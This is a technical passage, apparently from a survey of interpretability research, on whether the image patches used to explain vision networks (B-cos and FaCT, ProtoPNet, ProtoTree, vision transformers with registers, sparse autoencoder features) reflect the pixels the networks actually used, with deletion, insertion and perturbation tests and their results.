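The cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction, and B is a fixed setting greater than 1. Suppose B is 2 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. An input of (3, 4) points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. An input of (5, 0) has the same length, but its cosine is 0.6, so its weighted sum of 3 is multiplied by 0.6 to give an output of 1.8. High outputs require close alignment, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect, which tends to make the maps easier to read.

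For any particular image, the cosine is just a number, so it can be folded into the weights. Each layer then becomes a table of weights W(x) that multiplies its input. Multiplying the tables of all the layers together gives one weight for every pixel:

activation = Σ_p W_p(x) · x_p

FaCT adds a bias-free sparse autoencoder to find concepts. The autoencoder sets negative values to zero, which is the same as multiplying each value by 0 or 1, so the sum remains exact. The network's later layers work only from the autoencoder's output, whereas most researchers attach an autoencoder to a finished network just to observe it. The network's score for a class is therefore an exact sum of contributions from the concepts.

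This calculation loses no relevance and doesn't require choosing a rule. Networks without B-cos layers can also be exact. The shares in the toy network added up to exactly 10 because it had no biases. B-cos layers add pressure towards alignment, and networks that use them still classify photographs well.

On ImageNet, adding the autoencoders reduced accuracy by less than 3% across two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. That figure compares FaCT with B-cos networks that have no autoencoder, so it doesn't include any accuracy lost by switching from a standard network to B-cos layers. The autoencoders added little computing time. One network took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without an autoencoder and 108 to 112 seconds with one.

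Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured whether each concept picks out similar content in different images. For each image, they averaged DINOv2's features, giving more weight to pixels with larger contributions. They scored each concept by how similar these averages were between images, then subtracted the score for a concept with random maps. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for individual filters. In a late stage of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11.

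These gains are better evidence for the autoencoder than for the maps, because the individual filters came from B-cos networks and had maps of the same kind. The score also depends on DINOv2, whose features can reflect other parts of the picture, as the rabbit example showed. The score measures whether the highlighted regions look alike, which they could do even if the pixels had not caused the activation. In FaCT's user study, participants also rated its concepts as easier to interpret than individual filters.

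The researchers tested how much concepts contribute to the network's answer by removing them in order of importance. Accuracy fell more steeply when they ranked concepts by FaCT's own contributions than when they used the importance measures of earlier methods. In an earlier layer, accuracy collapsed after they removed just a few concepts. These concepts were active on every image, and the researchers suspect that they represent an average of all the network's activations. FaCT's ranking still did best when these concepts were left in place. The test removed concepts rather than pixels, so it is not evidence about the patches.

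### Why an exact sum does not predict a removal

The weights W(x) in the exact sum are specific to one image. If a researcher removes a patch, the weights on the remaining pixels change.

In the toy network, setting pixel 3 to zero reduces the target from 10 to 6, although the pixel's share of 6 would suggest a drop to 4. Unit B's input becomes −1, which the unit sets to zero, while unit A still gives 6. The new shares are 4, 2 and 0, which again add up exactly to the target. Pixel 2's share rises from 0 to 2, although its value is the same, because it no longer contributes negatively through unit B.

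The contributions in a B-cos unit can err in the other direction, understating how much removing a value lowers the output. With the input (3, 4), the two values contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to the output of 5. Removing the second value leaves (3, 0), for which the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. The output falls by 3.92, which is more than the second value's contribution of 3.2. The other 0.72 comes from the first value's contribution, which drops from 1.8 to 1.08.

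This matters most when an activation depends on context. A pixel can affect an activation by changing the weights on other pixels, without receiving a large share itself. In the rabbit example, an exact map might assign most of the activation to the grass, even though masking the rabbit makes the activation disappear. The patch of grass would then account for nearly all of the sum but leave out the rabbit.

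## Testing whether the displayed patch is the one the network used

To test whether a patch contains the pixels the network used, a researcher has to alter the image, rerun the network and measure what changes. ProtoPNet is a good test case because it displays patches as the reasons for its answers. One group has checked those patches by removing the highlighted pixels, and another by changing only the pixels outside the displayed box.

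### How ProtoPNet compares images

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, which begins with the convolutional layers of a standard network such as VGG16 or ResNet-34, followed by two layers of 1 × 1 filters. From a 224 × 224 photograph of a bird, these layers produce a 7 × 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 activations per cell. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as a cell's activations, and each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, for 2,000 in all.

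For every prototype and every cell, the network calculates a similarity score from the squared distance d² between their vectors, using the logarithmic formula from the previous section. If the formula's small constant ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2. The score drops to 4.6 when d² is 0.01, to 2.4 when it is 0.1 and to 0.7 when it is 1. This steep drop near an exact match affects the tests described below.

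The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype. It then calculates each species' total as a weighted sum of these highest scores. The weights start at 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. A late training step pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling out other species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a head prototype and its wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype.

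During the first stage of training, a prototype is a vector that helps to separate the species, and no picture corresponds to it. Chen and colleagues then apply prototype projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from any cell of any training image of the same species. Each prototype is then an exact copy of the activations at one cell of one training photograph, so the researchers can illustrate it with part of that photograph. They prove that if projection moves the prototypes only a little, the network's confident predictions stay the same.

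To choose the part, they upsample the similarity map and draw a rectangle around the highest 5% of pixels, as described earlier. They do the same for a new image. Some later papers give the threshold as the 90th percentile and attribute it to ProtoPNet, but the original paper gives the 95th. The lower threshold keeps twice as many pixels. In the bird example, the bump around the active cell covers only 8% of the image, so a box for the top 10% would have to extend beyond it.

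Chen and colleagues describe the training patch as a faithful picture of the prototype. The prototype's vector does come from the same photograph as the patch, but the rectangle marking the patch is drawn without accounting for the cell's receptive field. The rectangle can also depend on cells that played no part in the decision, because the percentile rule applies to the whole map and the network uses only the highest score.

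### Blacking out the highlighted pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested these displays on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. Besides ProtoPNet, they tested ProtoTree, which uses prototypes as the branching points of a decision tree. ProtoTree calculates similarity as e^(−d²) and sets every cell except the best match to zero before upsampling.

For each patch, Xu-Darme and colleagues ranked the pixels by upsampling and by the two attribution methods described in the previous section, SmoothGrad and PRP. For each ranking, they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image and recalculated the similarity at the original cell. They stopped at 2%, about 1,000 pixels, to limit how unfamiliar the altered images became. In one example, removing the pixels ranked highest by upsampling had almost no effect. Removing the 1% of pixels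 ranked highest by SmoothGrad cut the similarity to 2% of its original value, as did removing the top 0.5% ranked by PRP.

A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), adds a baseline that ranks pixels at random. The table gives the share of the original similarity that remained for patches in new images, averaged over all steps. A lower number means the method found pixels that mattered more.

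| Network and images | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

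Upsampling did worst of the three methods in every row, and for ProtoTree's birds it was barely better than chance. The gaps are smaller for the cropped birds, probably because the bird fills most of the frame. Results also varied widely from patch to patch. For PRP on new images, the standard deviation was between 0.19 and 0.34, so individual patches can be poor even when the average is good.

The random baseline shows a weakness in the test. Blacking out random pixels in the prototypes' own training images left an average of 0.77 of ProtoPNet's similarity on birds and only 0.60 on cars, though most of those pixels can't have been especially important. The loss probably comes from the steepness of the similarity formula near an exact match and from the network's reaction to black specks. Either would also add to the drop under the other methods, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy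 than the size of the drops.

Xu-Darme and colleagues also extended the deletions to 10% of the image to estimate the effective receptive field. With PRP, the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the image was deleted for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, but only at around 7% for ProtoTree. They suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes depend on larger areas, perhaps because all classes share them. The similarity formulas could also explain part of the gap. If d² doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, ProtoPNet's score falls by 17% (again with ε at 0.0001) and ProtoTree's by 2%. The formulas can't explain all of it, since ProtoPNet with VGG19 also needed about 7%.

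### How a display can invent a bias or hide one

If a patch shows a branch when it should show a bird, a user may conclude that the network identifies species by their surroundings. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured how often displays give this impression by comparing the top 2% of pixels for each patch with an outline of the bird. They counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird.

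| Patches | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, prototypes | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| ProtoTree, new images | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), new images | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), new images | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes were background according to the upsampled patches, but only one was according to PRP. The counts alone aren't enough to tell which display is right, because a network that used branches should produce patches of branches. In the deletion test, blacking out the pixels that upsampling highlighted barely changed ProtoTree's similarity scores, so most of the apparent bias toward background came from the display.

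How much real bias remains is less certain. SmoothGrad put 14.5% of ProtoTree's patches in new images on the background, 29 times as many as PRP. PRP's figure is more believable because it did better in the deletion test, but neither method shows everything a score depended on. For ProtoPNet with VGG19, all three methods placed at least a sixth of the patches on the background, so that network may well have a real bias.

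A poor display can also make a biased network look unbiased. In one of Gautam and colleagues' horse photographs, the upsampled map gave a user no reason to suspect the watermark. Cropping makes this more likely, because when a bird fills the frame, almost any box lands on it, even if the score also depended on the branch.

Xu-Darme and colleagues note that several later prototype networks, including ProtoPool and TesNet, inherited ProtoPNet's code and could have the same problem.

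### Changing only what lies outside the box

Deleting the highlighted pixels shows whether they mattered, but not whether other pixels did too. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) approached this from the other side in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They define misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that anyone could cause by altering only pixels outside the highlighted region:

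Δ = max ‖s(x) − s(x̄)‖

Here, s(x) is the map for the original image, and x̄ can be any version of the image that is unchanged inside the region. If Δ is zero, nothing outside the region can affect the map.

The researchers can't try every possible alteration, so they use projected gradient descent to search for a harmful one. They take the prototype with the highest score in the image and calculate how each pixel outside its box affects that score. They then change each of those pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeat this 40 times. A pixel can change by at most 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the total limit is 102 of 255 brightness levels, which would be easy to see. If the values are normalised in the usual way, it is about 23 levels.

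Sacha and colleagues report three main measures:

- Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where the overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's highest score falls.
- Rank change is the number of prototypes from other species that overtake it.

They also record how much the network's accuracy drops. The table gives their results for birds, averaged over three training runs, for networks based on ResNet-34. The second row for each network shows the best version after a change to its training, explained below.

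| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| with new training | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| with new training | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% → 78.0% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| with new training | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% → 77.4% |
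| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| with new training | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% → 81.5% |

With ordinary training, ProtoPNet's top score fell by almost a quarter when only pixels outside the displayed box were altered. Sacha and colleagues drew their boxes at the 90th percentile. The original 95th-percentile box lies inside theirs, so it leaves more pixels open to alteration, and the largest possible change in the score is at least as great.

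Activation change can mislead in either direction. It compares the highest score anywhere in the image before and after. If the score at the original cell collapses but another cell scores nearly as high, the measure barely changes. It also depends on how each network calculates similarity. TesNet, which projects the activations onto the prototype rather than measuring a distance, did far better than ProtoPNet. Sacha and colleagues found that TesNet was just as robust without its training penalties, so they think its similarity function is mainly responsible. TesNet's activations may therefore depend on context more than its small change in score suggests.

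Comparing backbones within ProtoPNet avoids this problem because the formula stays the same. When the researchers replaced ResNet-34 with VGG16, activation change fell from 23.7% to 7.0%. They attribute the improvement to VGG16's narrower receptive field, which fits the arithmetic earlier in this report.

### Training a network to rely on the box

The new training has two parts. The first runs each training image through the network twice, once complete and once with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region set to zero. It then adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the two resulting similarity maps. The extra run makes training about 40% longer on average.

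The second part, masking augmentation, alters half of the training images by covering one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, or by adding noise to the existing pixels. It adds hardly any training time. On birds, it alone cut ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 76.4% to 78.6%. On cars, it made almost no difference by itself (28.4% before and 28.3% after), but combining it with the strongest penalty cut the activation change to 1.3%. The extra run is therefore worth the time on some datasets but may be unnecessary on others.

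These results are encouraging for anyone building a new prototype network, but they don't help with a finished one, because retraining produces a different network with different reasons for its answers. Training on noisy images may also have made the networks harder to disturb in general. To check this, the researchers could attack the pixels inside the box too. If those attacks also became much weaker, the improvement would partly reflect general robustness.

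A more basic limitation is that the attack coordinates tiny changes across thousands of pixels to lower one score, and ordinary backgrounds don't vary like that. A large change in the score proves that outside pixels can matter, but not how much they contributed in the original photograph. A researcher could estimate their contribution by swapping in backgrounds from other photographs and measuring how much the score usually varies. A small change doesn't prove alignment either, because the search may have missed an alteration that lowers the score more. To rule out outside influence, the architecture must prevent any outside pixel from reaching the cell, which is the aim of *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*.

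### What blank pixels do to a network

When part of an image is blacked out, a network may respond to the black square as well as to the rest of the image. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. To test a ResNet-50, they divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them.

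The ResNet soon changed its answers, even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Depending on which squares they removed, it classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. With half of each image missing at random, its answers shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, which make some sense for an image full of black squares. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, its answers were already largely unrelated to the original subject.

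Blanking out parts of an image can disrupt the network, which is a serious problem for deletion tests. Jain and colleagues used LIME, which blanks out many combinations of regions and estimates each region's importance from the results, to rank image squares for a ResNet, a copy trained from a different random start, and a vision transformer. They then ran a deletion test on the ResNet with each of these rankings and a random one. All four rankings changed the ResNet's answers at about the same rate. The blank squares disrupted the ResNet so much that the test couldn't distinguish an explanation of the network from a random ranking.

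Jain and colleagues studied class predictions, not single activations, but a similar effect seems to occur at a single cell. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' random baseline, black specks covering at most 2% of a car photograph removed 40% of the similarity on average.

Other fills have different faults:

- Grey or black squares add sharp edges and corners.
- Random noise adds a texture.
- Blurring avoids sharp edges but leaves some of the evidence in place. If a filter responds to yellow, a blurred yellow beak may still activate it, and the test would wrongly suggest that the beak didn't matter.
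- A generated background looks more natural, but the generator may put back the very pattern the researcher wanted to remove.

Even the fill colour affects which squares LIME ranks highest. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight fill colours, the top-ranked squares agreed between colours only slightly better than random selections would.

### Dropping tokens instead of filling a hole

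A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so a researcher who removes a region has to fill it with something, such as black pixels. A vision transformer works on a set of tokens, each of which carries information about its position, so the researcher can discard the tokens for a region and run the network on the rest. If the researcher discards half of an image's 196 tokens, the remaining 98 keep their original positions, and the network has no black pixels to respond to.

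With this method, Jain and colleagues' transformer kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing. When its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old. In the deletion test, the transformer's own explanation now did best, followed by the one from a copy trained from a different start. The ResNet's explanation and the random list had little effect, as they should. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) illustrates the same contrast with masked photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly once the masked tokens are removed. The paper goes too far in claiming that removing tokens causes no missingness bias, because a network that always received 196 tokens in training may still respond abnormally to 98.

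The benefit comes from dropping the tokens, not from using a transformer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out squares in the images given to a transformer trained to find brain tumours. When they covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible, the network's answer changed from "tumor" to "healthy". They measured this bias by comparing how often the network predicted each class on masked and on complete images.

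They reduce it by adding a small layer after the network's outputs z, which computes Wz + b. They train W and b so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the network's output for the complete one. The correction works better with a separate W and b for each fraction of the image removed. It takes little compute and doesn't require access to the network's interior. This is a drawback for patches, because the layer corrects class scores but doesn't change the activations of individual filters.

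Jain and colleagues found that retraining the ResNet, a convolutional network, on images with half of the squares blacked out made it much more stable. The test then applies to the retrained network rather than the original, as with the training changes for prototype networks.

Removing fewer pixels is simpler. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) concentrates on removing 10% to 30% of an image, because large masks and unfamiliar fills dominate the result beyond that range. Even 10% is five times the limit that Xu-Darme and colleagues chose, and no single limit will suit every network.

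### Comparing scores between networks

A deletion score can at least rank different maps for the same network and fill. Comparing scores between networks is much riskier, as Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four networks to classify defects on silicon wafers from 64 × 64 pixel maps of the working and faulty chips. They used attention rollout, which builds a map from self-attention weights, for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. They used Grad-CAM for the other three. One of these, Swin-Tiny, is also a transformer, but its feature maps shrink with depth, as in a convolutional network.

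The table gives the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed, so lower is better. The last column repeats the test with maps from RISE, a method by Petsiuk and colleagues that covers an image with thousands of random masks and records the network's output for each.

| Network | Usual map, filled with zeros | Usual map, filled with blur | RISE map, filled with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
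| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With zeros as the fill, the transformer's map looks more than twice as faithful as those of the two convolutional networks. With blur, it drops to third and ResNet-18 comes first. Jia and colleagues reasonably treat zero as the better fill here because it is the normal background value in a wafer map, which it isn't in a photograph. They suggest that blurring a compact defect leaves enough of it for the network to recognise.

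The RISE column shows that the large gap between the networks came mostly from the kind of map. RISE's low scores may be partly because it hides parts of the image with zeros, as the test does. On photographs of manufactured objects, Grad-CAM beat RISE for all three networks that used Grad-CAM. That experiment used a different task and only one training run per network, so it mainly shows that the result for wafers isn't general. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score should be treated as a property of the network, map and fill together, not of the map alone.

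How the scores are processed after the test can also reverse a comparison. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines a vision transformer before and after most of its weights are removed. After the removal of 70% or 90% of the weights and retraining to imitate another network's outputs, the network's maps beat random ones in the insertion test by a larger margin than before (0.05 and 0.03 more). Dividing each insertion score by the network's confidence in the complete image shows a decline instead. Either calculation alone would make the matter look more settled than it is.

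Running the insertion test as well as the deletion test adds less independent evidence than it seems to. *READ* (2026), which explains networks for video, points out that inserting the highest-ranked regions produces the same images as deleting the lowest-ranked ones first. If both tests use the same fill, they also share its faults. *READ* repeats its tests with two ways of removing a region: filling it with the average of the clip and dropping its tokens. This is a better check, because a ranking of methods that holds under both is less likely to be caused by the fill.

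Good scores also don't guarantee that a map is useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness measure were all poor predictors of how useful attribution maps were.

### Which fault each test can detect

| Test | Fault it can detect | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the patch | The patch is in the wrong place | Other pixels that the activation also needs; damage from the fill |
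| Inserting only the patch | The activation depends on context | Whether the missing context or the unfamiliar fill kept the activation low |
| Altering only pixels outside the box | The activation can depend on context | How much the context matters in ordinary images |
| Comparing with an object's outline | The patch looks implausible | Whether the display or the network is at fault |
| Repeating a test with another fill | The result depends on off-distribution inputs | Faults that both fills share |

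DINOv2's background concept for rabbits shows why a deletion test isn't enough. Removing a patch of grass would probably lower the activation there, so the patch would pass the test. But inserting the grass alone would probably not restore the activation, because it also depends on the rabbit. Altering the rabbit while leaving the grass untouched would reveal that dependence.

None of these tests can show whether a viewer has picked out the right property of a patch, such as the bars on a blue feather rather than its colour.

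## Patches in vision transformers

In a convolutional network, the pixels that matter most to a cell usually lie near the cell's position. This is not necessarily true in a vision transformer, because self-attention lets every token draw on every other square of the image. If a researcher cuts out the square under the most active token, that square may have had little to do with the activation.

### How a token takes in other squares

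At each layer, the network multiplies every token by three learned tables of weights, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. A token's query determines which other tokens it draws on, its key determines which tokens draw on it, and its value is the content it passes on. Token i gives token j the weight

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a query. The weights for each token are positive and add up to 1. The network then adds the weighted values to the token's old vector:

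new token_i = token_i + Σ_j w_ij · v_j

Real layers also rescale the tokens, use several sets of queries, keys and values in parallel, and pass each updated token separately through a small network.

Suppose the bird photograph has only three squares, showing the beak, the branch and the sky. Each token has two numbers, one for beak content and one for branch content, and its value is a copy of the token. For simplicity, queries and keys are single numbers, so d is 1. The keys are 1 for the beak, 0.5 for the branch and 0 for the sky. The sky's query is 2, which gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The beak and branch queries are 0, so those two tokens weight all three values equally.

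| Token | Before (beak, branch) | Weights on beak, branch, sky | After (beak, branch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 5.3, 1.3 |
| Branch | 0, 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.3, 5.3 |
| Sky | 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2.7, 1.0 |

After one layer, the sky token holds more beak content than branch content, although its square of the image shows neither. A feature that measured beak content would have an activation of 2.7 there, but a patch cut from that spot would be plain blue.

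The beak's own token is still the most active, so the top patch would be right at this stage. Later layers may change that by adding more beak content to the sky token, or by replacing the beak token's content with something more general, such as "bird". Content can also travel indirectly. In the next layer, the branch token could pick up beak content from the sky token while giving the beak token almost no weight, so a single layer's weights don't show where a token's content came from.

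Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, measured how this mixing changes with depth in a small transformer. Most vision transformers have a class token, an extra token that belongs to no square and whose final vector summarises the image. Su checked whether the square whose token was most similar to the class token lay inside a box drawn around the main object. The square was inside the box more often in the early layers than in the deep ones. But the early layers were much worse at outlining objects, so the mixing also brings in information that the network needs.

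### High-norm tokens

In some networks, a few tokens retain almost no information about their own patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes these tokens in large transformers, where they made up about 2% of the total and had far higher norms (vector lengths) than the rest. Most of them were in uniform background areas, such as an even stretch of sky.

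Darcet and colleagues tested what high-norm tokens contained by training simple classifiers on one token at a time. The classifiers identified the subject of the photograph much more accurately from a high-norm token than from an ordinary one. High-norm tokens were worse, however, for predicting the token's position in the image or reconstructing the pixels of its square. They proposed that large, well-trained networks learn to recognize redundant tokens and reuse them to store information about the whole image.

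If that is correct, these tokens can mislead anyone who cuts out patches. A feature that represents the whole scene could be most active on a blank bit of sky, and the researcher would then publish a row of blank patches or name the feature "sky".

### What registers change

Darcet and colleagues addressed this by giving the network extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any square of the image. The network can store global information in the registers, which the researchers discard at the end. Adding them removed the high-norm tokens from the background and made the feature maps smoother. The DINOv2 network mentioned earlier has 261 tokens per image: 256 for squares, one class token and four registers.

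Adding registers originally required retraining the network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the high norms to a small set of units and redirected their output to an extra token while the trained network was running. The results were comparable to those with trained registers. The method is useful for explaining a network already in use, although it slightly changes the network's computation.

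Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that registers hold global content. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses the registers, instead of discarding them, to exchange information between the images in a sequence. *YARD* (2026) aims to reduce false statements by models that describe images. It uses registers as a deliberately degraded view of the picture because they keep its general meaning but don't correspond reliably to particular squares.

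In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that high-norm tokens store texture. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the registers and the high-norm tokens of a small DINOv2, then had an AI model, Gemma 3, caption the nine patches where each feature was most active. The captions for register features described objects and other high-level content, while those for high-norm features described texture and background.

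The captions are weak evidence for this. High-norm tokens occur mainly in the background, so patches cut at their positions will show background whatever the tokens contain. A second check avoids this problem by mapping the activations into CLIP's space and comparing them with text, but the researchers report only that it agreed with the captions. They also counted the top 2.37% of tokens in the eighth layer as high-norm. A fixed percentage always selects some tokens, even in a network without distinct outliers, and earlier work had found the clearest outliers in much larger versions of DINOv2.

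The other experiment measured how much the network relies on each kind of token. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the network's patch vectors and the originals by 48%, compared with 0.3% for high-norm features. But removing the five least active register features had almost the same effect (47%). The network depends on its registers, but the experiment doesn't show what the individual features represent.

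Registers also don't stop ordinary mixing. The DINOv2 in which Fel and colleagues found the background concept that depended on a rabbit already had registers. Su treats high-norm tokens as a symptom of a wider problem, in which information about the whole image spreads through the patch tokens. In Su's network, adding four registers raised the overlap between predicted and true object regions from 42.8% to 44.3% on one dataset but slightly lowered it on two others. Changing the weight formula so that many weights can be exactly zero raised the overlap to 48.8% on the first dataset and also improved it on the other two. Su trained only one small type of network and hasn't yet repeated the runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

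### Labelling a feature by its most active patches

Most recent work on transformers explains features from a sparse autoencoder rather than single units. The autoencoder takes a token's vector h, computes a much longer list of activations z, and rebuilds the vector from them:

z = max(0, W_e(h − b))

ĥ = W_d z + b

Each entry of z is one feature. Training adjusts the tables W_e and W_d to make the rebuilt vector ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. To keep them at zero, some versions penalize the sum of the activations, and others keep only the largest few. In one typical set-up, a vector of 768 numbers becomes 24,576 activations, of which about 30 per token are above zero.

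This training does not name the features. To name one, researchers usually run the autoencoder on many images, pick out those that activate the feature most, mark the most active squares and look for something they have in common.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did this by hand for about 6,600 features from all the layers of three transformers. It reports that features were much easier to name when the viewer saw the most active patch as well as the whole image. Many features in the early layers seemed meaningless until the viewer looked at the patch. One responded to L-shaped corners that fell inside a single patch, but not to corners split across several. Features in later layers drew on more of the image. One in the sixth layer picked out the foreheads of many animals.

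The same work describes position detectors, features that are active in a certain row, column or square of the grid, whatever the image shows there. If photographs tend to have sky at the top, the patches that activate a top-row detector most strongly would mostly show sky, and a researcher would probably label the feature "sky". Averaging the feature's activation at each position over many varied images would reveal the mistake.

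### CaFE: tracing a feature to image patches

Han, Kim and Kwak's method, CaFE, replaces the most active patches with the patches that caused the activation. Han and colleagues used an openly released CLIP network, ViT-L/14, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet's training images.

For each feature, the method targets the activation at the token where the feature is most active. It traces this activation back through the autoencoder and then the transformer using AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to self-attention. Each image patch receives a score, and the highest-scoring patches become the explanation.

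An insertion test checked these explanations by adding squares to a blank image. The feature's activation recovered much faster when the squares were added in the order given by CaFE than in order of the feature's own activation. AttnLRP also did better than three other attribution methods, including plain gradients. Even features that looked local showed a modest gain, which suggests that some of the relevant pixels often lie outside the most active square.

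The "Despair" feature was active only when the image contained a frowning face as well as the spilled pills, so a patch of pills would illustrate it better than the floor, but still incompletely. Another feature, which looked like a detector of open mouths, responded to a roaring face and needed the eyes and nose as well.

In the earlier check of the first 100 features per layer, the only mismatches before the ninth layer came from features active at the class token, which has no square to cut out. Mismatches peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the mismatched features included "knight in armour" and "three". It makes sense that "three" has no natural location, since the number of objects is not a property of any single object.

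The 14% figure is uncertain for reasons beyond subjective judgement. Even a random sample of 100 features would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. And the first 100 may not be typical, because Han and colleagues used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested groups of features. The earliest group has to rebuild the vector without the others, so its features tend to be broader. If the features are in the usual order, the share could be lower among the rest.

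The insertion test has the same weakness as other tests that use mostly blank images, so its ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than its exact recovery values.

### Sorting features by information scope

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) sort features without judging each one by eye. They shift the image slightly to estimate each feature's "information scope", their term for the area its evidence comes from.

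They first enlarge the image so that it is one square wider and taller than the network's input. They then cut out two overlapping crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. For ViT-L/14, each crop has 16 × 16 squares, and the two share 15 × 15 squares with identical pixels. The crops differ only in the position of these squares in the grid and in the strip of image around the edge. If a feature responds to a beak, its activation should stay on the beak in both crops.

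For each feature, the researchers take the five images that activate it most and measure how far its activation moves within the shared area. They use the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the activation in the first map must travel to form the second. They then divide this distance by the diagonal of the shared area to get the contextual dependency score. In ViT-L/14, the diagonal is 21.2 squares, so a feature whose activation moves 10 squares scores 0.47.

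In every network, most features had low scores and a separate group had high scores. Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the two groups for each of three CLIP networks.

| Network | Threshold | Features below it | Features above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 17,329 (71%) | 7,247 (29%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 27,887 (85%) | 4,881 (15%) |
| ViT-L/14 with larger images | 0.13 | 22,323 (68%) | 10,445 (32%) |

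The 15% for ViT-L/14 is close to Han and colleagues' 14%, but the two teams used different layers and definitions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The thresholds are also fairly generous. In ViT-L/14, a feature can move by an average of four squares and still count as local, although most local features moved much less.

Removing the local features from ViT-L/14 roughly halved its overlap score for outlining objects, from 26.7% to 13.9%, while removing the other features barely changed it (26.4%). The local features therefore carry most of the detail about which objects are where. The classification results were less clear. In the network with larger images, accuracy rose slightly whichever group of features the researchers removed.

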